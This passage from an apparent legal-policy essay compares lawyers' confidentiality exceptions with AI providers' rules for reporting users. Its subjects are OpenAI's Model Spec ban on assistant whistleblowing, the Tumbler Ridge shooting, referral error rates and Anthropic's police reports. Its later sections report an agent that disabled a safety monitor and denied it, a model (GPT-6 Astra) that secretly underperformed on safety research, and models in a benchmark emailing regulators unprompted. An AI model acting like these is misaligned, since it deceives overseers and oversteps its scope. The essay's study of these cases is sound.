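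The tipline is the best part of the proposal. It resembles the exception that lets a lawyer consult another lawyer before deciding what to disclose, and if the experts judged a dark short story to be fiction, the police would not have to visit its author. But the experts would receive a stranger's private conversation, and Van Dort does not explain what duty of secrecy they would owe. Providers might also send them far too much, since a provider would lose little by sending an unnecessary report but could be fined for missing a necessary one.

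Section 2258A is also a weaker precedent than it appears, because it requires providers to report only offences that have apparently already happened and leaves the reporting of planned ones to their discretion. Threats of violence are nearly always about the future, so a rule that copied this distinction would again permit reporting without requiring it. The European Union's Digital Services Act is a closer model. Van Dort describes it as requiring large online platforms to inform the authorities promptly about content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety.

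She concedes that a mandate might not settle a case like Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's staff had seen the conversations and found no credible, imminent threat. Under a duty with that threshold, someone would still have had to judge whether the threat was credible and imminent, though outside experts would have made that judgement if the flagged messages had gone to the tipline.

A mandate would also have no effect on conversations that the provider cannot read. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) describes a WhatsApp mode, launched in May 2026, that uses hardware to prevent Meta from reading users' conversations with its AI. This gives users a stronger assurance of secrecy than a privacy policy does. It also prevents Meta from noticing a threat in those conversations, and a duty based on actual knowledge would not require Meta to look for one.

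## An assistant that may not report and a company that may: OpenAI's Model Spec

The Stored Communications Act regulates providers, not their assistants, however the courts read it. The developer's own rules mainly determine what an assistant may disclose on its own. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 forbids the assistant from reporting wrongdoing on its own initiative, but the company keeps the power to report users.

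### The ban and the company's note

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Developers, here businesses that build products on the model, outrank the users of those products, and OpenAI outranks both. "Root" rules rank highest and come only from the Spec and its detailed policies. Nobody can override them in a conversation, not even OpenAI through a system message.

One root rule, "No other objectives", limits the assistant to goals that follow from its instructions and the Spec. OpenAI lists goals the assistant must never adopt, including making money for OpenAI, evading shutdown and "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality (e.g., whistleblowing, vigilantism)". The rule therefore forbids autonomous reporting, in which an AI system contacts an outside party about its principal's conduct without being instructed to.

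The rule allows some reports. The assistant may consider law and morality where this is "strictly instrumental" to following its instructions. If a hospital tells its assistant to notify the regulator of every missing dose of morphine, an assistant that sends the notice is following its instructions. The hospital's instruction works like a client's informed consent under Rule 1.6(a). Because developers outrank users, a company could apparently have an assistant pass on what its employees type, much as a company's lawyer may take an executive's misconduct to the board.

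In a note under the rule, OpenAI says that it automatically monitors conversations for violations of its usage policies and, "after human review, may refer to law enforcement" cases that involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm or "other severe public safety risks". OpenAI has since changed how it applies this threshold.

OpenAI rewrote the Spec on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight".

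Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar", with the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. That judgement covers the whole document, so it does not establish that the reporting ban survived word for word. But the new guidance is in keeping with the ban. According to Mowshowitz, the model should warn people who are about to make a mistake and then let them make it.

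### Refusing, objecting and staying in scope

The assistant can refuse to take part in some kinds of wrongdoing. Root rules, for instance, forbid it from helping with violence or weapons, whatever the user or developer wants. But OpenAI also tells the assistant never to refuse a request unless its rules require it, so the assistant has no general right to refuse on grounds of conscience. If a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the assistant should write one. A lawyer has more freedom, since the Model Rules generally let a lawyer drop a client whose plans the lawyer finds repugnant.

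The assistant may also object. OpenAI compares it to a conscientious employee who may "politely push back" when a request conflicts with established principles or the user's own interests, but who respects the user's final decision. In one example, an assistant is following security instructions on a company's internal wiki, some of which would turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders control of the company's accounts. The assistant should stop, tell the user what it has found and ask for confirmation.

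This resembles the persuasion the ABA recommends before a lawyer discloses anything. If persuasion fails, a lawyer whose client is about to kill someone can call the police, but the assistant can only refuse to help.

A third limit is that the assistant must work within an agreed scope, which sets the tasks it may take on, the side effects that are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. Sending an email counts as a side effect. The assistant may not exceed its scope even when doing so would apparently help the user. Any other agents it uses must observe the same limits, so it can't avoid the ban by asking another agent to write to a regulator. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 text adds that the model should not get around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action.

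OpenAI applies the same principle to personal matters. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant may suggest ways to raise the problem but must never itself message the colleague. Suppose John Zimmerman had shown a chatbot the medical report on David Spaulding's aneurysm. The chatbot could have told him that Spaulding might die, urged him to speak up and drafted the letter, but it could not have sent the letter without Zimmerman's approval. Warning him might well have been enough, because he would probably have agreed to speak up.

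It would do less for a lender that has already relied on the assistant's work. A lawyer who learns that his letter to a bank was false can make a "noisy withdrawal", which means resigning and disowning the letter. An assistant has no equivalent. It can refuse to write another letter and tell the borrower why, but writing to the bank would normally fall outside its scope, so the bank would go on relying on the false letter.

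### One exception, for the company

Rule 1.6(b) lets the lawyer who hears a secret reveal it in seven listed situations. The October 2025 Model Spec lists no such exceptions for the assistant but describes one for the company. OpenAI may tell the police about an arson threat, though it doesn't have to, and the assistant may not.

OpenAI's exception is narrower than the lawyers' exception for death and bodily harm in one respect, because it requires an "imminent" threat, the word the ABA dropped in 2002. A slow leak of plutonium could therefore qualify only as one of the "other severe public safety risks". That phrase makes the exception broader in another respect, because it could cover an attack on a power grid or a hospital's computers before anyone could show that a death was reasonably certain. The lawyers' list has no such catch-all, but it has two exceptions for fraud. Forged leases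 would probably not count as a public safety risk under OpenAI's exception.

The note is not a complete list of OpenAI's disclosures either. Courts can demand users' conversations, and OpenAI may also have to report child sexual abuse material. Only the assistant's side is closed, while the company's side consists of a permission OpenAI wrote for itself, other laws and its privacy terms. OpenAI can change that permission without asking a court or a professional body.

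This division of labour has an advantage over the lawyers' system. Someone other than the agent that heard the threat decides whether to report it, and a reviewer who sees many such conversations may be better at recognising a joke than a lawyer who hears one serious threat in a career. But the reviewer usually knows the user only from a transcript, while Lynne Dickison had much more information when she decided that her client's threats were serious. The arrangement also depends on automated monitoring, whereas lawyers' clients don't have to let a stranger's software scan every meeting for signs of danger.

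### Why OpenAI wants the assistant to stay silent

OpenAI explained its reasoning for the Spec as a whole in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). The company says its goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow the ranked instructions "even when some people might disagree with the result". It argues that if it trained them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

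This is a good reason not to give a model a general licence to act on its conscience, but a weaker reason to deny it a short list of exceptions. If a legislature allowed an assistant to report a planned murder, OpenAI would not be imposing its own morality by letting its model do so. And OpenAI's reviewers already have to decide what counts as a severe risk to public safety.

The company also values predictability. It compares the Spec to a constitution supplemented by case law, and argues that published rules restrain change because anyone who wants a different rule has to alter the text openly. Specific rules also reduce the variation between answers to similar requests. A flat ban on reporting is more predictable than any list of exceptions, because users don't have to wonder whether the assistant will decide that one applies, though they still have to wonder whether the company will report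 them.

OpenAI's best argument is that the assistant can rely only on what it sees in the current interaction. It "rarely knows the user's full situation", how its work will be used or what safeguards exist outside the model. A bookkeeper who finds a strange payment can ask a colleague about it, but a model may be looking at a draft, a training exercise or half of a correspondence without knowing it.

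The number of conversations makes this worse. Suppose an assistant handles 10 million business tasks a day, and 100 of them contain real evidence of a grave crime. It recognises 95 of the 100 and raises a false alarm in one of every thousand innocent tasks. That produces about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its reports would be correct. If human reviewers then dismissed 99% of the false alarms and passed on 90% of the real cases, the police would receive about 86 real cases and 100 false ones. These invented figures show why a provider would want people to check the reports, and why a model that is right far more often than a lawyer could still do more damage.

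Someone could also plant false evidence. If an assistant reported crimes, a company's enemies could get it investigated just by putting a forged memo where the assistant would read it. OpenAI tells its models to give no authority to instructions in documents and web pages, and not to reinterpret the rules because a message claims that thousands of people will otherwise die. The drawback is that the assistant must treat an honest plea the same way as a dishonest one.

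### When the agent is the only witness

The main objection to the ban is that an AI agent working for a business may be the only one, apart from the wrongdoer, with evidence of a grave harm. Suppose a drug company uses an AI agent to compile the results of a clinical trial, and the agent finds that a manager has deleted several patients' deaths. A few years ago, nurses, statisticians and clerks would have handled those records, and any of them could have called the regulator. The fraud at OPM also needed staff, and the company's chief in-house accountant eventually wrote to its lawyers. If software replaces the staff, the wrongdoer no longer has to worry that one of them will talk.

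Under the October 2025 rules, the agent could object to the false report and, where required, refuse to finish it. But the objection might go to the manager who deleted the deaths, and he could write the report himself or switch to a model that would finish it. OpenAI might notice the conversation and treat it as a severe risk to public safety, but if its contract with the drug company prevented it from reading the agent's work, it would have nothing to report.

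The usual argument for secrecy only partly answers this objection, because a company that relies on an agent for its paperwork can hardly keep the paperwork from it, whereas a client can avoid telling a lawyer about a crime. The company could still choose a provider whose agent stays silent, and if enough companies did so, a rule for one provider's models would protect few patients.

A better answer is to give the agent someone inside the company to report to. Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already makes a company's lawyers report up the chain in this way. The Spec allows the same arrangement, because a developer can instruct the agent to make such reports. An honest company might do this voluntarily, but the arrangement would protect outsiders from a dishonest one only if a law required it and someone checked that the reports did not go back to the manager.

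The 2026 text apparently creates one such channel, though for a different problem. Mowshowitz reports that the model should flag evidence of misalignment, or of failures in the oversight of AI, and any disagreement with the decisions people make about it. This gives OpenAI a chance to learn about a badly behaved model, but it does not warn the drug company's patients. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model what to do in hard cases, where examples would most help it apply a rule about silence.

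### Loyalty within the law

Lawyers are an unusual model for a business agent, because the law allows most agents to speak more freely. The Restatement (Second) of Agency (1958), a summary of the general American law on agents, lets an agent reveal a principal's confidential information to protect someone else's superior interest. An agent who learns that the principal is committing a crime, or is about to, has no duty to keep it secret. Because the rule is a standard rather than a closed list, a bookkeeper or broker has to judge which interests are superior. The October 2025 Spec is stricter than the rules for lawyers, which are stricter than those for ordinary employees.

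That order looks strange, since an AI system that books flights or sorts invoices has little to do with a defendant's need to speak frankly with his lawyer. Its silence has to be justified by its unreliable judgement and the number of conversations it handles. Those reasons could weaken as models improve and companies find better ways to check the models' reports.

Some legal scholars have used agency law to limit what an AI agent does for its principal, but have not addressed what it discloses. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to their principals only within the law, and should refuse to commit serious crimes even when ordered to. Human agents have no duty to obey unlawful orders, and many refuse them. An official who wants to break the law would no longer face such refusals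 if he could replace his staff with AI agents that obey every order.

A limit based on legality fits the Spec fairly well, since both rely on refusal. It would require the drug company's agent to refuse to falsify the trial, but not to alert anyone. It also would not cover harm that breaks no law. Zimmerman's silence about the aneurysm was probably legal, so an agent loyal to him within the law could have helped him stay silent.

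Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains why borrowing from agency law may not be enough. Kolt doubts that the usual ways to keep an agent faithful, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work well on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. Unlike a bookkeeper, a model that abuses a permission to disclose can't lose a job or a lawsuit, so its makers have to produce the right behaviour in training.

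### Whether models keep to the rules

OpenAI concedes that its models do not fully follow the Spec, because training can lag behind the text, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can never cover every situation. It adds that a model may behave correctly in training for reasons that lead it to behave wrongly elsewhere. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their own makers' published rules, cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users more, contrary to the Spec.

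*SnitchBench* (2025), by the software developer Theo Browne, directly tested whether models report wrongdoing. Browne gave models internal documents from a fictional healthcare company that was hiding deaths in a drug trial, and tools for contacting people outside the company. In some runs, he also told them to act boldly in the service of values such as integrity and public welfare. Models from several companies emailed regulators, and some also wrote to journalists. They contacted outsiders much more often when he had told them to be bold.

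Browne's test shows that the drug company's agent is a plausible case, and that a few words from a developer can change what a model does with a secret. It is poor evidence of how often models report people in ordinary use, because the documents left little doubt about the crime and the bold instructions came close to asking for a report. Under the October 2025 Spec, a developer's vague appeal to conscience should not override a root rule. Companies have also replaced the models he tested, so his results do not show how current ones would behave.

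A model can also break the rules without reporting it outside the company. According to Constantin, OpenAI revealed in October 2026 that an agent had taken out a safety monitor and then denied it. A month earlier OpenAI had adopted a voluntary policy on such disclosures, and published six reports on its models' behaviour alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

In November, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) described a more worrying case. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's strongest models, abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they gave it certain safety research. OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10% when it was to make AI safer. It did not tell the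 researchers that it was holding back.

The difference of six percentage points means Astra completed over a third less of the safety work. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for successful results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

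Astra kept its principal's secrets, so a list of exceptions to confidentiality would not have covered what it did. A lawyer who finds a case repugnant may try to withdraw but may not stay on and lose it deliberately. Withdrawal lets the client hire someone else, but a client who doesn't know the lawyer is losing on purpose has no reason to. OpenAI's researchers were in the position of the deceived client, and they could easily have concluded that the safety methods they were testing did not work.

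OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. They were checking for misconduct by the model, not for users who threaten to kill someone, so their failure does not show that the company would miss such a threat. But it does make the assistant's promised openness harder to rely on, because a business that expects its agent to object openly may take silence for agreement, and Astra's silence did not mean that it agreed.

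## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the threshold for reporting a user to the police

OpenAI forbids its assistant to report users but reserves that power for the company, so its staff have to decide how dangerous a conversation must look before they call the police. In June 2025 they read the conversations of a Canadian ChatGPT user named Jesse Van Rootselaar and did not call the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

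### From the ban to the shooting

The attack killed eight people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*. It was Canada's deadliest school shooting in almost four decades, according to Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026).

Eight months earlier, OpenAI's software had flagged Van Rootselaar's conversations as possible warnings of real violence, and employees reviewed them. OpenAI closed the account for breaking its usage policy. Employees debated whether to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided that the conversations did not meet the threshold for doing so. OpenAI told the police about the conversations only after the killings, the Canadian radio station 620 CKRM reported.

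The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who open new accounts, but the company found the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

Banning a user without reporting them to the police ends the company's part in the matter but warns nobody. The quiet resignation of OPM's law firm had the same weakness, so the next firm closed six more fraudulent loans. A ban can also keep the company from seeing what the user does next, since the user may move to another company's chatbot.

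### The letter to Canada's AI minister

The Canadian government called OpenAI to a meeting in Ottawa on 24 February. Two days later O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence. She explained that in June 2025 the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, to allow for the possibility that a user might be about to commit violence without discussing "the target, means, and timing" in a conversation. Experts in mental health and behaviour now helped with difficult cases. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on how readily the software raises a flag. She wrote that the account OpenAI had banned in June would be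 referred to the police under the new criteria.

That last statement is hard to test. Staff who know what a user went on to do will see stronger warnings in the transcript than they would have seen at the time. A better test would apply the new criteria to other accounts that looked much the same in June 2025 but belonged to people who hurt nobody. If the criteria would also refer hundreds of those people to the police, they would do much more harm than one correct referral suggests.

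O'Leary said OpenAI had begun working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", which was before the shooting. She did not mention anyone reviewing accounts banned under the old criteria. If the looser criteria were already in use by early February, reviewing those bans might have led OpenAI to the attacker in time.

### How "imminent" lost its force

OpenAI's public wording barely changed. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, it still set the threshold at "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but called its criteria "flexible" and repeated that a user need not spell out the target, means and timing.

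Suppose a reviewer reads three users' conversations. The first user names a former manager, mentions a rifle and chooses Friday as the day. The second has spent weeks asking about past school attacks and how quickly police arrive, and writes bitterly about classmates, but never names a school or a date. The third is drafting a revenge thriller. If the criteria require a target, a means and a time, the reviewer will report only the first user. Under flexible criteria, the reviewer would probably report the second too, and might report the third by mistaking the thriller for a real plan.

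This moves the threshold from a rule towards a standard. It can now cover a user like the second, but the result depends more on the reviewer, and users can no longer tell from the published wording what will get them reported.

When the ABA dropped "imminent" from its confidentiality exception, it let lawyers act on a distant danger, but they still need reasonable certainty. OpenAI instead reduced the evidence its reviewers need and still requires the violence to be close in time.

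The ABA's deletion of "imminent" fits Tumbler Ridge better. In June 2025 the shooting was eight months away, so the danger, however credible, was not imminent in the ordinary sense. If OpenAI would now refer that account, either it no longer uses "imminent" to mean soon, or it is counting the chance that a user with unknown plans might act soon. Users would have learned more if OpenAI had openly deleted the word. A lawyer's test might not have led to a referral either, because reviewers with only a transcript might not have thought anyone's death reasonably certain.

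OpenAI also made a smaller change, from saying in the October 2025 Model Spec that it "may" refer cases to the police to saying in April that "we notify law enforcement". Read literally, the April wording is closer to a mandatory exception, but nobody outside the company can punish it for not reporting a case.

### Why nearly all flags are false

To miss fewer attackers, a provider could send more of its software's flags to the police. But real cases are extremely rare, which is also a problem for an assistant that reports crimes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has a billion users and 100 of them are planning to kill someone. The software catches 90 of the 100. It also raises a false alarm about one in every 100,000 harmless users, which would be a very low error rate.

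The software wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless users, or about 10,000 people out of a billion. It also flags 90 dangerous users, so only about 0.9% of the 10,090 people flagged are dangerous. If the provider sent every flag to the police, officers would visit about 111 harmless people for each dangerous one.

Catching more of the attackers hardly changes this. If the software found all 100, about 1% of its flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms helps more, but even with only one false alarm per million users, about 8% of flags would be correct.

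Software may flag a violent phrase from a history essay, but a person can usually tell that it is harmless. People therefore read flagged conversations before any report to the police, in stages that OpenAI described in April. Trained staff consider the flagged messages alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They dismiss most harmless cases, ban some users and pass the most worrying cases to a smaller group, which assesses the risk using "structured criteria".

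The reviewers' threshold still matters a lot. Suppose strict criteria lead them to refer half of the 90 real plans and only 20 of the 10,000 harmless users. If the company then makes the criteria flexible, the reviewers refer more of both.

| Invented example | Strict criteria | Flexible criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Real plans referred, out of 90 flagged | 45 | 72 |
| Harmless users referred, out of 10,000 flagged | 20 | 200 |
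| Share of referrals that are correct | 69% | 26% |

Using the flexible criteria sends the police to 27 more people who are planning a killing, but also to 180 more harmless people, or nearly seven for each extra plan. If the police can stop only a third of the plans they hear about, that rises to 20 harmless people for each killing prevented.

Most people would probably accept 20 short, polite police visits to save a life, but they might not accept 20 armed raids. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how the police respond to a referral, which the provider does not control.

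The example makes reviewing look simpler than it is. People do not divide neatly into planners and harmless users, and some who mean what they write will change their minds. Reviewers who see thousands of dark jokes for each real threat may also become too quick to dismiss the next flag.

### More than 200 referrals in a quarter

OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to the police and other authorities between July and September 2026, or over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the company did not name the countries or agencies involved, separate threats against particular people from broader plots, or report the number of arrests or charges. The company also gave no figures for earlier quarters and no number of users or conversations.

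Without that information, the total is little help in judging whether the threshold is right. Either column of the invented table could produce 200 referrals in some period, but with very different shares of harmless people among them. The number of users the reviewers considered and decided not to report is also missing. Van Rootselaar was in that group in June 2025, so the most serious mistakes would be there.

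OpenAI wrote that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused the farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

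Counting back 54 days puts the start of his detention around 20 June, so OpenAI must have referred him before the quarter it was describing. The case may still be a success, since a child could have been in real danger. But an arrest does not show that a referral was correct, and a company choosing its own examples has little reason to include a mistaken referral.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to any particular figures.

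### The man in Florida

The best-documented referral helped protect a woman whom the user was already harassing. *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* (Lopez, 2026) reports that a 25-year-old former financial analyst used ChatGPT to plan the kidnapping, rape and murder of his ex-girlfriend, and that OpenAI alerted the FBI.

凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that in March a Florida man began telling ChatGPT about his break-up, his ex-girlfriend's interests and the places she often went. He soon moved on to threats and said he would kill her by the end of the month. In May federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. An officer who read them thought they showed repeated rehearsal and planning, well beyond venting.

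The police then checked on the woman. She was 21 and had broken up with him by phone because she was afraid to do it in person. He had kept contacting her from numbers generated by different apps, and she had saved screenshots of many threatening messages. The police arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation.

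This user had given a target and a time, so he would probably have met even strict criteria for reporting. He also claimed to have bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said that he owned no guns (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). OpenAI's reviewers could not have checked from the transcript whether he owned guns. The police also had the woman's screenshots, which showed that he was acting on his obsession.

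The officer noticed that the file contained only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complained of the same omission in his client's file. Lawyers who use an exception may reveal only what is necessary, which is a good reason to send less, but the replies can change what a message means. If a chatbot has written "You are the villain; what do you do next?", the user's answer looks much less like a plan.

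A provider also has its own reason to withhold the replies, because they may show its product encouraging a killer. In The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), former OpenAI employee Marple said the company was reluctant to volunteer evidence that could make its technology look bad. He was describing the company's general attitude to reporting, not what happened to either file. The police should still receive enough of the replies to understand the user's words.

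### When the provider is the target

In August 2026 a user of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), the man wrote on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic told the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday. Anthropic also banned his account. He told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and as of 4 September the police had not arrested him.

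Nearly four days was a long time to wait if the threat was serious, and it gave staff time to ask what else they could find out if they doubted it. Brinsa found no published account of when a person first read the messages or what threshold that person applied.

In the second case, a woman in Florida told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" her county sheriff's office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's software flagged the messages and human reviewers passed them to the police. By 30 September deputies had arrested her at home and prosecutors had charged her with a felony under a statute on written threats of mass shootings. The sheriff said she had told investigators that she used AI like a "diary".

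Even if her explanation is true, she may still have been dangerous, since people can plan a shooting in a diary. But the messages are now also the alleged crime. When Jeffrey Purcell warned the police about his client's arson threat, the Massachusetts court kept prosecutors from using the conversation. A Claude user has no comparable protection, so messages reported to prevent a shooting can become the main evidence for convicting a user who never meant to shoot anyone.

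Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September, lets the company give the police personal data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The harm need not be imminent, and the permission covers more threats to property than the lawyers' exceptions do. For example, it would cover a user's plan to burn down an empty warehouse, which a lawyer usually could not report if nobody could be hurt and the lawyer's services played no part.

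The threat to Amodei raises a further problem, because the company that judged it was also the intended victim. Critics have raised the same problem with the exception for lawyers' own disputes, and with the ABA committee's decision that lawyers may report clients who rob or shoot them. Anyone may report a threat against themselves, but people usually learn of such a threat because it was sent to them, whereas Anthropic found this one by monitoring its customers' conversations.

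Anthropic may apply a lower threshold to threats against itself. Focal News, a small San Francisco outlet, found in *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) that the company had filed at least nine police reports during the year over threats to its staff and offices, five of them about conversations with Claude. In some cases Anthropic identified the user though its own security staff doubted the threat was credible. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) reports that Anthropic also sent the FBI the messages and data of a man in South Korea who had threatened its headquarters. Police visited him and found no dangerous materials.

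Anthropic has some reason for caution. Brinsa mentions that days after the August messages, security guards stopped a man in the company's lobby who said that an executive would be killed. Anthropic also knows more about its own offices than about strangers' lives, so it may be better at judging threats against itself. Even so, it should have to meet the same threshold when it is the target. A simple safeguard would be to let reviewers outside the security team decide, without telling them whether the target is Amodei or a member of the public.

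### What a mistaken referral costs

A person reported by mistake may face anything from an awkward conversation to armed police. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis lists an armed police call-out in Strasbourg and the Tumbler Ridge shooting as examples of what is at stake when companies refer users. Newman (2026), a reporter on technology regulation, names a French weapons raid and the Canadian shooting as the events behind the growing debate. An armed call-out can be the right response to a credible threat, but it endangers everyone in the building, including relatives who never used the chatbot. Somebody could also cause one deliberately by typing threats into another person's account.

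OpenAI has given this sort of harm as a reason for restraint, telling reporters that it worried about unfounded referrals because a police interrogation can be so distressing. The harm would be smaller if the first visitor were not always a police officer. The Associated Press reported in *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (ABC News, 2026) that 21 American prosecutors asked AI companies on 3 December to refer serious threats to the police "or mental health crisis teams". A crisis team seems better suited to a frightened teenager than to a man who has described waiting for his ex-girlfriend with a gun.

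Reporting also harms people who are never reported. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* described the anger when OpenAI disclosed that staff read some conversations and may call the police. According to Unpublished's *Why Forcing AI Companies to Report Violent Threats Might Be a Mistake*, people use chatbots to work through difficult emotions in private and will change or abandon those conversations if anything they write could lead to a police report.

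This is the same argument lawyers make about candour, and the evidence for it is similarly thin. Chatbot users probably know the rules no better than lawyers' clients do, but they see headlines about a woman arrested over her "diary". Each publicised arrest may therefore make users less candid than a change in the reporting criteria would.

When a user stops confiding in a chatbot, the loss to society depends on the user. Someone with violent thoughts but no plan may lose a place to calm down, and the chatbot can no longer suggest a helpline. If the user is planning a massacre, they lose an adviser, which is good, but the provider also loses its chance to notice. The first group must be vastly larger. Their loss is real but usually small, and it would not show up in referral figures.

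This has to be weighed against the eight deaths in Tumbler Ridge. A referral in June 2025 might not have prevented them, because the police would have had to find enough evidence to act and keep watching for eight months. The law professor Diab writes in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that the real failure may have been in mental health care and crisis support. But a referral would at least have given people with more information than OpenAI a reason to look. For threats to kill, that seems worth a fair number of unnecessary police visits, as long as trained people read the whole conversation first and the police treat the referral as a lead to check. The case for reporting is much weaker for vague anger with no sign of a plan, where false alarms are most common.

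Some warnings don't need to go to the police. In April OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, whom the company can notify if the user may need support. The user agrees in advance, much as a client can consent to a lawyer's disclosure. This suits users in despair better than users planning an attack, few of whom would choose a contact likely to stop them. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations with users who fixate on seriously hurting someone. That would keep the chatbot from reinforcing the fixation but, like a ban, wouldn't warn anyone.

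### What outsiders can find out

Lawyers' clients can read the exceptions, the official comment and the opinions of ethics committees, while chatbot users have much less information about when a company will report them. Christakis wrote in June 2026 that the criteria, volumes and error rates for referrals were almost entirely hidden from the public. OpenAI's total for the third quarter has since revealed a small part of the volumes.

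Brinsa also describes a paper that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published on 23 November. In *AI Accomplices?*, Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno searched the websites of Anthropic, Baidu and Meta for the steps between a flagged message and a call to the police. The websites are a sensible place to start, because a user deciding what to type has no better source. They can show what a company has failed to explain, but a company that keeps a careful procedure private would look the same as one with no procedure.

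Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies cover what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly, by what threshold, or what happens to conversations below it. OpenAI has explained more about its stages of review, but not the criteria it uses in them.

Companies should not hide how likely and how serious a danger must be before they report a user. They have some reason to keep the phrases that trigger a flag secret, since a list would help attackers avoid them, but that reason does not extend to the threshold itself. The lawyers' threshold has been public for decades, and knowing that it uses the words "reasonably certain" does not help someone who wants to kill.

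Diab proposes that Canadian governments negotiate agreements with the providers and involve police and mental health experts in writing the reporting criteria. michaelgeist.ca (2026), a Canadian law blog, instead recommends a law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. The proposals complement each other because outside experts can improve the criteria, and disclosure lets others see whether companies apply them.

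Publishing more totals would not be enough without police reports on how many referrals they found credible and an independent review of a sample of the conversations that reviewers dismissed. Eight people died before OpenAI discovered that its decision about Van Rootselaar was wrong. An auditor who read a few hundred dismissed cases each quarter might find the next such mistake earlier, but strangers would then be reading more private conversations.

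## One AI agent and five discoveries: the lawyers' list applied to a company's bookkeeping system

The people whom OpenAI and Anthropic reported to the police had typed their threats into a chatbot. An AI agent that works for a company learns most of what it knows from the company's files and email, and the contract may prevent the AI provider's reviewers from reading any of it. If the agent finds something terrible, there may be no referral team to decide what to do. The fictional case below tests how well the lawyers' exceptions would suit such an agent.

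A chemical company, the largest employer in a small town, lets an AI agent keep its books and handle its email. The agent prepares invoices, pays suppliers, files reports and can write to people outside the company. In one month, it makes five discoveries.

- Two laboratory reports show an industrial solvent, at forty times the legal limit, in two wells that supply the town. The plant manager filed the reports and told nobody.
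- Invoices that the agent prepared in good faith describe sales that never happened. The finance director used them to get a $4 million bank loan. The bank has paid $3 million and will pay the rest on Friday.
- A memo shows that a warehouse manager stole $90,000 of the company's stock. A court jailed a former clerk for the theft, and she is still in prison.
- An email that appears to come from the same laboratory reports solvent in the well at the primary school. A rival company forged it, but the agent does not know that.
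- Board papers record a decision to close the plant next year. The closure is lawful, but it will put 600 people out of work and probably ruin the town.

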